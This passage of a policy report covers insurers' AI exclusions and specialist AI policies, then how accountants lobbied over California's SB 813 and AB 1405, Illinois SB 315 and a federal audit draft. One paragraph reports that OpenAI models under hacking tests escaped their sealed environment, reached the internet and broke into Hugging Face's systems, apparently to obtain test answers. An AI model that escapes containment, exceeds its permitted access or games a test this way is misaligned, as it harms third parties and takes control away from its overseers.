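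Governments also can't repeat the Gujarat trial on AI companies, because there are far too few companies to divide into two groups. They could randomise individual tests instead. If developers released 50 models over a few years and each went through 20 tests, governments could assign the 1,000 tests to evaluators working under different rules for pay and re-checking. That would be enough to find out which rules make evaluators more truthful, and to separate the effects of rules that the Gujarat trial could only test together.

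## Insurance contracts: what insurers cover and exclude for AI

If a business's chatbot libels a rival, its insurer may have to pay, even if neither the business nor the insurer thought about AI when they signed the policy. Standard policies usually cover a broad kind of harm, and the insurer must pay for it unless the wording excludes the cause. Insurance lawyers call this "silent" cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers accepted silent cover as AI spread through ordinary business, and how they have now begun to name AI in their policies, often to exclude it.

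### Silent cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight, was "silent" in March 2026. Exposure is silent when a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. His many co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

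The 90% figure can only be rough, because insurers don't record most of this exposure, but other evidence also suggests that they know little about it. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, cited by CSIS, found that underwriters collect little data on how clients use AI. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

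Silent cover weakens the incentive to use AI safely. Suppose two engineering firms use AI to draft designs, and only one has an engineer check every drawing. If their insurer never asks about AI, both pay the same premium, and the careless firm passes part of its risk to the insurer at no extra charge. But the insurer has money at stake, so it may eventually start asking.

Clients can't rely on silent cover either, since they may learn what it includes only when a court decides. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Those claims weren't about chatbots, but an AI developer with old policies could also find that its insurers don't have to defend it.

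### The standard exclusions and Berkley's broader one

General liability insurance is the basic policy that protects a business when outsiders sue it. Most American insurers base these policies on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the international standards body also called ISO. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims.

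ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Each is an optional endorsement, an extra page that an insurer may attach to a policy. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes what each form removes from coverage and quotes a much broader exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley.

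| Exclusion | Technology | Cover it removes | AI-related cover it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Generative AI | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | None for generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Generative AI | Personal and advertising injury only | Bodily injury and property damage |
| CG 35 08 | Generative AI | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and finished work | None for generative AI |
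| Berkley's exclusion | Any AI | Any claim tied to the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI | None |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. The definition includes both a chatbot that answers a question and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do far more damage.

The ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and even a slight connection may be enough. If a builder uses AI for one estimate and that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim, even if the builder did everything else without AI. Lyons expects a new generation of court cases over how broadly the exclusions apply.

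Berkley's exclusion applies to AI used by "any person or entity", so it can apply even if the client never used AI. It also applies to "alleged" use. A liability insurer normally pays for its client's lawyers once someone makes a claim that the policy would cover if true, but CSIS points out that a plaintiff who merely mentions AI could cause the defendant to lose cover. Plaintiffs usually have good reason to avoid this, because they want the insurer's money to be available, but a careless sentence in a complaint might be enough to trigger the exclusion.

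The choice between the ISO forms would matter in a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist uses a company's chatbot to design a pathogen, and the victims' families sue the company. Its insurer would owe nothing if the policy included CG 40 47, but might have to pay for the deaths, up to the policy limit, if it included the narrower exclusion, CG 40 48. An insurer that chooses the narrower form avoids paying for libel and copyright suits, which are common, but keeps a small exposure to the rarer and worse harm.

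### How far the exclusions have spread

Most American insurers have to file new policy wording with state regulators, so their plans are partly public. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports a count of these filings by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By July 31, 2026, it had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record.

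The 2,369 are filing records, not policies or insurers. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, whether it then attaches the form to a million policies or to none. The count therefore doesn't support the headline of a later article that cites it, Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The count also leaves out insurers that specialise in unusual risks and don't file their wording in this way, so it may understate how widespread exclusions are.

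CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, including some of the largest, such as Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI filings from January 1 to April 21, based on data from Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings.

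About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss uses up the basic policy. This is probably the most important detail for catastrophic risk, because insurers moved early to exclude generative AI from the coverage that would pay for the largest losses.

State regulators have seldom objected. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that they had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. In the Insuraviews data, regulators approved only about 41% but rejected under 1%, so the difference between the two approval rates may come mainly from filings still under review. When regulators refused, they objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws or clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend its client.

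Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG asked for that option and said it had "no plans to implement" it, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In April 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that many existing insurance programmes still covered AI losses. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. But CSIS says no institution has a national map of what American businesses can and cannot insure, so the share that has lost cover is unknown.

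In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions, for agentic AI. Insurers are cautious partly because lawsuits are increasing quickly. CSIS cites data from the AI insurer Testudo showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The sums involved also vary too much for insurers to calculate a sensible average. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's invented discount, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims.

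CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This somewhat overstates how far insurers have retreated from AI risks, because each kind of policy covers only certain losses in any case. For example, a policy against employees' discrimination claims would not normally pay for a stolen patent.

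### Specialist policies and what they require

Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has sold one, aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and client agree on a target for an AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re can measure the system's performance fairly directly, and in one case it evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring how well it performed.

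Munich Re's subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. Its examples of insured accidents include an AI-controlled air-conditioning system that leaves a slippery floor and an AI-written installation guide that leads to water damage.

Armilla offers each client up to $25 million of cover for hallucinations (false statements by an AI system), poor performance and breaches of regulation. It is a managing general agent, so it designs and sells policies while other insurers provide the capital, here the Lloyd's syndicates of Chaucer and Axis Capital. Such an agent usually earns commission on sales, so it has less reason than its backers to turn away a risky client, although the backers can end the arrangement if losses mount.

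In January 2026, Testudo launched a policy for companies that use AI systems supplied by others. At least initially, it refused to insure AI developers. The policy covers injury, property damage, libel, copyright claims and leaked data. According to Big “I”, Testudo monitors AI lawsuits to follow trends in liability, and it promised to spare clients "invasive, time-consuming audits". Without audits, the policy is easier to sell, but Testudo will learn little about whether a client's safeguards work.

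AIUC asks for much more. It offers up to $50 million per client and makes cover conditional on certification against its own standard, AIUC-1. Outside evaluators test the client's AI agents every quarter, and the agents must reach set benchmarks to pass. To limit hallucinations, the standard calls for filters that check whether an answer has a basis in source material, and for citations that users can follow. Trout and colleagues contrast this with the international management standard ISO 42001, which requires testing but sets no score to reach. (AIUC employs three of the report's authors, which the report discloses.)

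In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared AIUC-1 to SOC-2, a security certificate that start-ups use to reassure business customers. The hope is that AI companies will accept strict tests because certification and insurance help them win contracts. Of the products now on sale, AIUC's comes closest to the model Ben-Shahar and Logue described, in which the insurer requires precautions in return for cover.

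But AIUC-1 deals with businesses that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A customer-service agent could pass every test without anyone checking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

QBE offers an endorsement that covers fines under the EU's AI Act, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It pays only if the client can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. The condition is sensible, because a promise to pay any fine would weaken the law. But it also makes the cover narrower than it sounds, since a company that can prove compliance shouldn't often be fined.

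All these policies leave a large gap in coverage for the models themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses buy access to, so one faulty model could hurt thousands of an insurer's clients at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would help keep insurers solvent, but it would also remove their financial interest in faults that only a frontier developer can fix.

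### What frontier developers can buy

OpenAI has the largest insurance cover publicly known for any frontier developer, which Aon arranged and the Financial Times put at up to $300 million in October 2025. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on AI risks, said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for model providers. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's reported cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds.

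| Sum | Amount | Share of California's $1 billion threshold | Share of a $500 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla's highest limit | $25 million | 2.5% | 0.005% |
| AIUC's highest limit | $50 million | 5% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 30% | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 150% | 0.3% |

Halving a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe would save OpenAI's insurers only about $150,000 a year in expected claims on $300 million of cover, which is less than it costs to employ one good safety engineer.

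Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. This fear differs from that of most AI safety researchers, because 10,000 claims over bad tax advice could ruin an insurer without anyone dying.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using captives, which are in-house insurance companies. Trout wants to stop developers from relying on them. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, only the developer's own money is at risk.

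Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and rivals have similar terms. A customer who pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000. Developers separately promise to protect customers from intellectual property claims.

These caps would not protect a frontier developer from people injured in a catastrophe, who would not have signed its terms and could sue it for everything it owns. Insurance would cover a few hundred million dollars at most, so beyond that the developer is largely self-insured, by choice or by default.

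An incident in July 2026 showed a lack of preparation for claims by third parties that have no contract with an AI developer. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some models in what it believed was a sealed environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account. Coverage for such an attack under a victim's own cyber policy may depend on how the policy defines "user", since a rogue AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor.

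Insurers can't easily raise their coverage limits by studying the models more closely. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted release and outdated public tests prevent insurers from evaluating frontier models, leaving them to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share with insurers summary scores from classified tests of what models could contribute to weapons or cyberattacks. That might help, but an insurer that saw an alarming score could refuse to sell coverage.

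### What insurers have asked of governments

Insurers' best-documented request, made in their state filings, is for permission to exclude AI. They may yet seek the compulsory insurance and government support that Stigler's theory predicts, but exclusions are a simpler way to avoid the largest losses.

Brokers have been more enthusiastic about AI insurance in public. Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurers' requirements "act as a form of guardrails". John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both may well be right, but brokers earn money from policy sales and do not have to pay the claims.

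The more ambitious plans for insuring catastrophe come mainly from academics, think tanks and start-ups:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to require liability insurance for AI companies, on the model of nuclear power.
- CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop above layers of private and industry money, to be introduced in stages. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, funded the paper, which also recommends licensing them.
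- Trout and colleagues suggest combining a mutual owned by frontier developers with a government backstop and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AIUC could gain business from several of these ideas.

Employees of QBE and Generali helped write the last of these, but that doesn't commit their companies to it. Few plans have come from large insurers, though they may have lobbied more than this suggests, because trade associations also work through consultations and private meetings. It is unclear how hard the insurers have pressed for or against a role in catastrophic AI risk.

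In more modest proposals, CSIS and AIUC's coalition both call for a shared database of AI incidents and a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar duty for cyber risk, starting in 2019. The existing guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, is a 2023 bulletin that covers how insurers should govern and test their own AI and monitor it for bias, but doesn't address their clients' AI risks.

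Lawmakers affect this market most through liability, since a company that cannot be sued has little need for liability insurance. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it later that year.

The EU extended its product liability rules to software and AI in 2024, but Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, argues that the reform keeps the limits that made the old rules ineffective. Where victims must rely on national negligence law, insurers face fewer claims and developers have less reason to buy cover.

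China is promoting AI insurance more directly. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, and a state-controlled insurer already sells cover for claims over AI-generated content. The aim is to speed up adoption, which may be useful industrial policy but is a different goal from preventing catastrophe.

### Whether exclusions press companies to be safer

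Exclusions could in principle improve safety, because a company that loses its silent cover has to bear the risk itself or buy a policy that comes with tests. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want their cover back. Trout and colleagues call the exclusions a healthy correction in one respect, which is that insurers never priced the cover being removed. They also advise insurers to start excluding AI catastrophes now instead of withdrawing in a panic after one, as insurers did with terrorism in 2001.

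Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think worries about uninsurable AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, which supports their case to some extent.

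A less hopeful reading of the exclusions is that insurers are simply leaving the market. Trout and colleagues themselves describe exclusions as a market exit with "no clear path to re-entry". Trades Coverage found no standalone product in the ordinary regulated market that would restore the cover that exclusions take from contractors. Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Exclusions also won't change the behaviour of companies that don't know they have lost cover.

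The wording favours this second reading. Neither the ISO forms nor the quoted part of Berkley's exclusion contains an exception for companies that test their systems. A hospital that checks every AI-written note would lose the same protection as one that checks none, so the exclusion gives both a reason to use less AI but doesn't reward careful use. An exclusion that lapsed once a client passed an independent test would reward such care. The Insuraviews analysts expect some insurers to move in that direction by restoring cover for AI use that clients disclose and allow others to audit.

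Exclusions also put most of the pressure on the wrong companies for preventing a catastrophe. They mainly affect construction firms, hospitals and shops that use AI, which can't make a frontier model safer. These businesses could refuse to buy models without better guarantees, but only a few developers sell frontier models, and even large customers report accepting contract terms they would reject from other suppliers.

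The combination of exclusions and conditional cover could work reasonably well for everyday harms once the specialist market grows. But insurers appear to be withdrawing from catastrophic risks, because none is offering developers large amounts of cover in return for better safety.

### Insuring the victims

Specialist insurers also need the AI market to grow. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, all from AIUC, argue that insurers want both wider adoption and careful risk management because they profit from each. This is plausible for a chatbot that hallucinates, where fewer errors mean fewer claims and more customers. It is less convincing if safety requires a developer to delay a model for a year. The insurer would lose a year of premiums from everyone who would have used the model, while most of the benefit would go to people it doesn't insure.

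Insurers have a large stake in preventing AI catastrophes even if they don't cover developers, because they already insure many of the potential victims. If someone used a frontier model to attack 5,000 businesses at once, cyber insurers could owe billions of dollars even if none of them insured the developer. A pandemic started with AI's help would cost life and health insurers far more than any AI policy now on sale would pay out. These companies would benefit from safer models, but insuring the victims gives them no contract with the developer through which to demand safety improvements.

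Insurers could lobby for stricter rules on developers, as US auto insurers did for airbags, or they could exclude this kind of loss from the victims' policies too. Lobbying takes years and also benefits every competitor, while an exclusion applies from the next renewal and protects the insurer however careless the developer is.

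## The legislative record of accountants and audit organisations

While insurers have mostly asked governments for permission to exclude AI from their policies, accountants have asked for a larger role in auditing it. Since early 2025, their professional bodies have told federal and Californian officials that AI audits should follow the rules certified public accountants (CPAs) already use. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and the drafts of those laws show how far this proposal advanced.

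### What the profession asked for

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA, 2025) replied that buyers and users of AI will want assurance beyond the developer's own claims, and that CPAs already have a system for providing it. The AICPA is a trade association with more than 431,000 members, but it also writes the licensing exam, a code of conduct and the US auditing standards for private companies.

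Its letter covered the rules that bind auditors more than it covered AI. Nearly every state accountancy board has adopted the AICPA's code, which requires independence and competence. An outside reviewer checks a firm's quality system every three years. The AICPA's attestation standards set out how to plan an engagement, how much evidence to gather and how to report the result. Accountants who don't understand the subject must bring in specialists who do.

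The AICPA suggested that a government programme could adopt its standards by reference, which would save officials from writing their own. It did not ask for compulsory audits or a monopoly. But a law that refers to a private association's standards lets the association change the rules later without new legislation.

CalCPA (2026), the profession's association in California, went further. It listed assurance in new fields among the issues for its lobbying day at the state capitol. Its issue paper, *Building Trust in Emerging Systems*, asked the state to build on the CPA framework for both sustainability reports and AI. It also asked legislators not to admit providers that "lack comparable independence, ethical and professional standards, and regulatory oversight".

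CalCPA's request to limit who may compete is largely what Stigler's theory predicts. The theory also suggests that the associations would ask for compulsory AI audits, but neither did, and CalCPA warned against moving before standards were ready. This caution may be sincere, but it is also good strategy, because specialist evaluators have a better claim to the work today and a law that waits for formal standards gives accountants time to catch up.

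The largest accounting firms were preparing to sell the service in any case. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Deloitte, EY and PwC were developing assurance for AI products. A 2024 KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies found that 91% of business leaders thought regular audits were the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. Legislative staff in California cited the survey in support of an AI audit bill. However, KPMG sells audits, and it had published the results as a study of AI in financial reporting.

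### SB 813 and the certificate as a legal shield

California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. In 2025 it became a plan for private bodies that would certify AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an entry in the news organisation's database of state bills, includes the later versions with their deletions.

In the first AI version, the Attorney General would designate a "multistakeholder regulatory organization" for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for handling risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. If a designated organization certified a model that later injured someone, the developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defence, which would defeat the lawsuit except in cases of intentional misconduct.

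According to the bill's findings, legal protection would reward careful developers and encourage investment. Few companies will join a voluntary scheme without some reward, but a certificate that blocks lawsuits is valuable even if it provides no information. If a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in injury claims and certification would remove 60% of that cost, the certificate is worth $60 million a year to the developer. The developer would do best to buy it from whichever certifier demands the least, and the bill allowed the Attorney General to designate several certifiers.

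The draft contained one good safeguard against this. The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, so a lenient certifier risked losing its business. For catastrophes, though, the liability shield would have further weakened developers' already weak incentive to prevent them, because a developer unable to pay the full damages might have been spared even the part it could pay.

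A second version in 2025 weakened the liability shield to a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced convincing evidence that it hadn't. The third version removed the presumption, renamed the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs), and put a new state commission in charge of designating them.

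The IVO idea comes largely from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, explained that the state decides what outcomes it wants, such as safety and privacy, and accredited private experts verify whether an AI system achieves them.

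### The July 2026 amendments and the final SB 813

By June 16, 2026, the bill gave one of the commission's seven seats to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses and disciplines accountants. The committee's analysis for a hearing on July 1 described amendments that gave the profession itself a larger part:

- The regulator's seat went to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience with AI assurance.
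- Part of the minimum standard for an AI system became the "design and implementation of internal controls". These are the procedures, such as sign-offs and records, that a company uses to make sure its own rules work.
- Professional accountancy bodies joined the list of organisations whose standards the commission had to evaluate.
- The commission now had to consult CPAs as appropriate, where the June text had only allowed it to.

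The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the changes only to "stakeholder feedback". CalCPA's issue paper had asked for much the same things, but CalCPA is not among the organisations that registered a position on the bill. Others who had made similar points could also have prompted the wording. The Board of Accountancy had complained in 2025 about inconsistent qualifications for AI auditors, and technology trade groups had called for credentialed auditors in a letter against a companion bill.

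| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the private assessors | Effect in a lawsuit | Place for accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate is a defence | None named |
| Second AI version, 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care | None named |
| First commission version | State AI commission | None | None named |
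| June 16, 2026 | State agency, on the commission's criteria | None | Seat for the head of the state licensing board |
| July 2026 amendments | State agency, on the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Seat for a practising accountant, and a role for accountancy bodies |
| Law signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No seat, and no mention of CPAs |

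Most of the accountants' gains did not last. Legislators deleted the commission, including the accountants' seat on it. The next draft still put CPAs first among the people the Government Operations Agency should consult, but the final law refers only to "AI auditors". Legislators also removed the phrase about professional accountancy bodies. The agency must still consider standards from "national and international auditing and assurance organizations" and align its own criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable.

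The wording about internal controls stayed in the final law and became more important. The next-to-last draft defined an AI audit as a check on whether a system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final law defines it as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply. An auditor would now check whether a developer ran the biological tests it promised to run, rather than whether the model passed them, as the draft would have required.

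That loss is smaller than it sounds for now, because California has no safety test that a frontier model must pass. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But if the state ever sets such a test, it will need to change its definition of an AI audit.

The final SB 813 gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for IVOs. An applicant must describe its qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency has to consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with technical expertise and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. Working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

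No company has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The signed bill also no longer includes the rule that a certifier could lose its designation if a model it certified did serious harm. Instead, the agency must write procedures that consider failures such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. An IVO that kept careful records but missed a lethal flaw might therefore keep its designation.

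The law keeps only a weak link between audits and lawsuits. An audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. Either side can use the audit, and a judge would probably have admitted it even without this provision. A clean report could still sway a jury, so developers have some reason to prefer a lenient auditor, but much less than they would have had under the 2025 drafts.

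### AB 1405's registry and its exemption for CPAs

SB 813's companion, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), regulates the auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the committee that analysed both bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) reviewed the first version and described a public list of auditors who would accept some basic rules. The bill did not require anyone to be audited.

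The bill stalled in August 2025. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost at $5–10 million a year. The Board of Accountancy opposed the bill at that stage, warning of inconsistencies in who could perform audits and of overlapping regulators. Legislators revived it a year later, rewrote it on August 25, 2026, and passed it on August 30. The governor signed it and SB 813 on September 9.

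From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register. The requirement applies to auditors, not developers, and it isn't demanding. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the text and the official analyses, applicants pay a fee, list any certificates they hold and describe their procedures. They don't take an exam, and the state will announce that registration is not an endorsement.

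Registered auditors then have to follow several rules:

- They may not audit a client if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though an ordinary fee doesn't count.
- They may not assess a system or control that they designed or ran for the client.
- They may not look for a job with the client during the audit, or assign someone who was responsible for the audited matter as the client's employee in the past year.
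- Their report must describe any deficiencies, what they did not assess, and material gaps in the evidence or access they received.
- They must keep their records for ten years.

The 2025 version was stricter in places. It banned auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, while the final law bans this only until the audit ends. The final law also omits an explicit ban on knowingly making false statements in a report, although general laws against fraud still apply.

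The August rewrite added the exemption for CPAs. A registered CPA or accounting firm counts as satisfying the rules on independence and report contents if it complies with the California Accountancy Act, the AICPA's code of conduct and the AICPA's attestation standards, and if its report addresses the subject the law requires. CPAs must still register and keep records, and they must not punish employees who report violations.

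The exemption may change little at first, since the AICPA's standards address many of the same matters. It could matter more over time because CPAs are deemed to satisfy the duty to follow any further standards on independence or competence that the Government Operations Agency adopts. As the text reads, a small AI testing laboratory would have to meet any stricter standards the agency adopted, while an accounting firm could keep following the AICPA's. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

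So the profession got part of what CalCPA had asked for. California recognised the CPA framework as good enough for AI, but it also admitted competitors without a CPA licence. No document shows that accountants requested the exemption. The organisations listed as supporting or opposing AB 1405 do not include CalCPA, the AICPA or any of the Big Four. The only commercial audit firm listed is A-LIGN, which sells security and compliance audits and supported the bill.

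Registration fees could also favour large firms. The law lets the agency charge up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If it recovered $5 million a year from 50 auditors in equal shares, each would pay $100,000. A Big Four firm could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with ten researchers might have to lose one to pay it. The agency could avoid this by charging according to size or drawing on general state funds.

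The registry covers audits of internal controls, processes and systems necessary for compliance with state law. It would probably not cover a laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen but does not assess compliance. This spares the laboratory some paperwork, but it also means that California's independence rules for people who check procedures do not apply to many of those who measure catastrophic risk directly.

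The public may not learn what a registered auditor finds, because the report goes to the client and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The law's whistleblower clause protects an auditor's employees who reveal that the auditor is breaking the registry's rules, but not those who reveal that the client's model is dangerous.

### Illinois's compulsory audits and the federal draft

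Neither Californian law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, but Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) requires one every year, conducted by a third party that the developer hires. The bill applies to companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The governor signed it in July 2026 and the audits start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

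The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which compared the Illinois bill with California's, the report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any material departures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The lead auditor must sign it, name the audit team and disclose conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

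It is less clear who may do this work. The committee's account mentions no licence or government approval. It quotes a requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use almost the same phrase as the name of their rulebook for financial audits, so they could argue that the requirement refers to them. A specialist evaluator could reply that "best practices" covers its work too. Illinois will need to settle this before 2028, preferably before the first developers sign contracts.

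The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer complies with the law and follows its own safety framework. Suppose two developers promise to test for biological risks. The first promises a month of work by outside experts, and the second promises an afternoon with a standard questionnaire. Both could pass if they did what they promised, unless the auditor concluded that the questionnaire fell short of what the law requires a framework to cover.

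A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require more of auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to retain one semiannually. The IVO would verify compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and risk reduction were adequate. Developers would have to give it access to unredacted records and staff. The Center would review the results and could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence or refer cases to the Attorney General.

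This would bring an IVO closer to Kraakman's chaperone, since it would know enough to judge a developer's conduct and a regulator would read its reports. The IVO would be a full gatekeeper only if a bad report could stop a release. The proposal was a discussion draft with no legal force when the committee described it in July 2026.

### Who supported what

| Organisation | SB 813, July 2026 | AB 1405, August 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
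|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | Sponsor | Support | No position recorded |
| Anthropic | No position recorded | Support | Support |
| OpenAI | No position recorded | No position recorded | Support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | No position recorded |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose | No position recorded |

The blanks reflect only the Californian committee papers, and organisations may have taken positions elsewhere. Even so, it is a little surprising that two of the largest AI developers backed the only state law that compels them to buy audits, since developers looked well placed to defeat such a law. The main opposition in California came from trade groups, which also represent many companies that use AI without building frontier models.

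Cost may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic publicly support audits. A $5 million compliance audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer earning $10 billion a year, but 1% for one at the $500 million threshold. A large developer may also prefer one audit it finds acceptable to a different rule in every state. Both companies could also believe in audits.

In 2024 Anthropic thought that outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement, but wanted industry and government to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have an evaluator publish its own view of a developer's risk report, including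 any disagreement. It also suggested pooled funding, so that an evaluator would not depend on one developer's money. No law described here requires this much, and an auditor registered in California could meet every rule without publishing anything.

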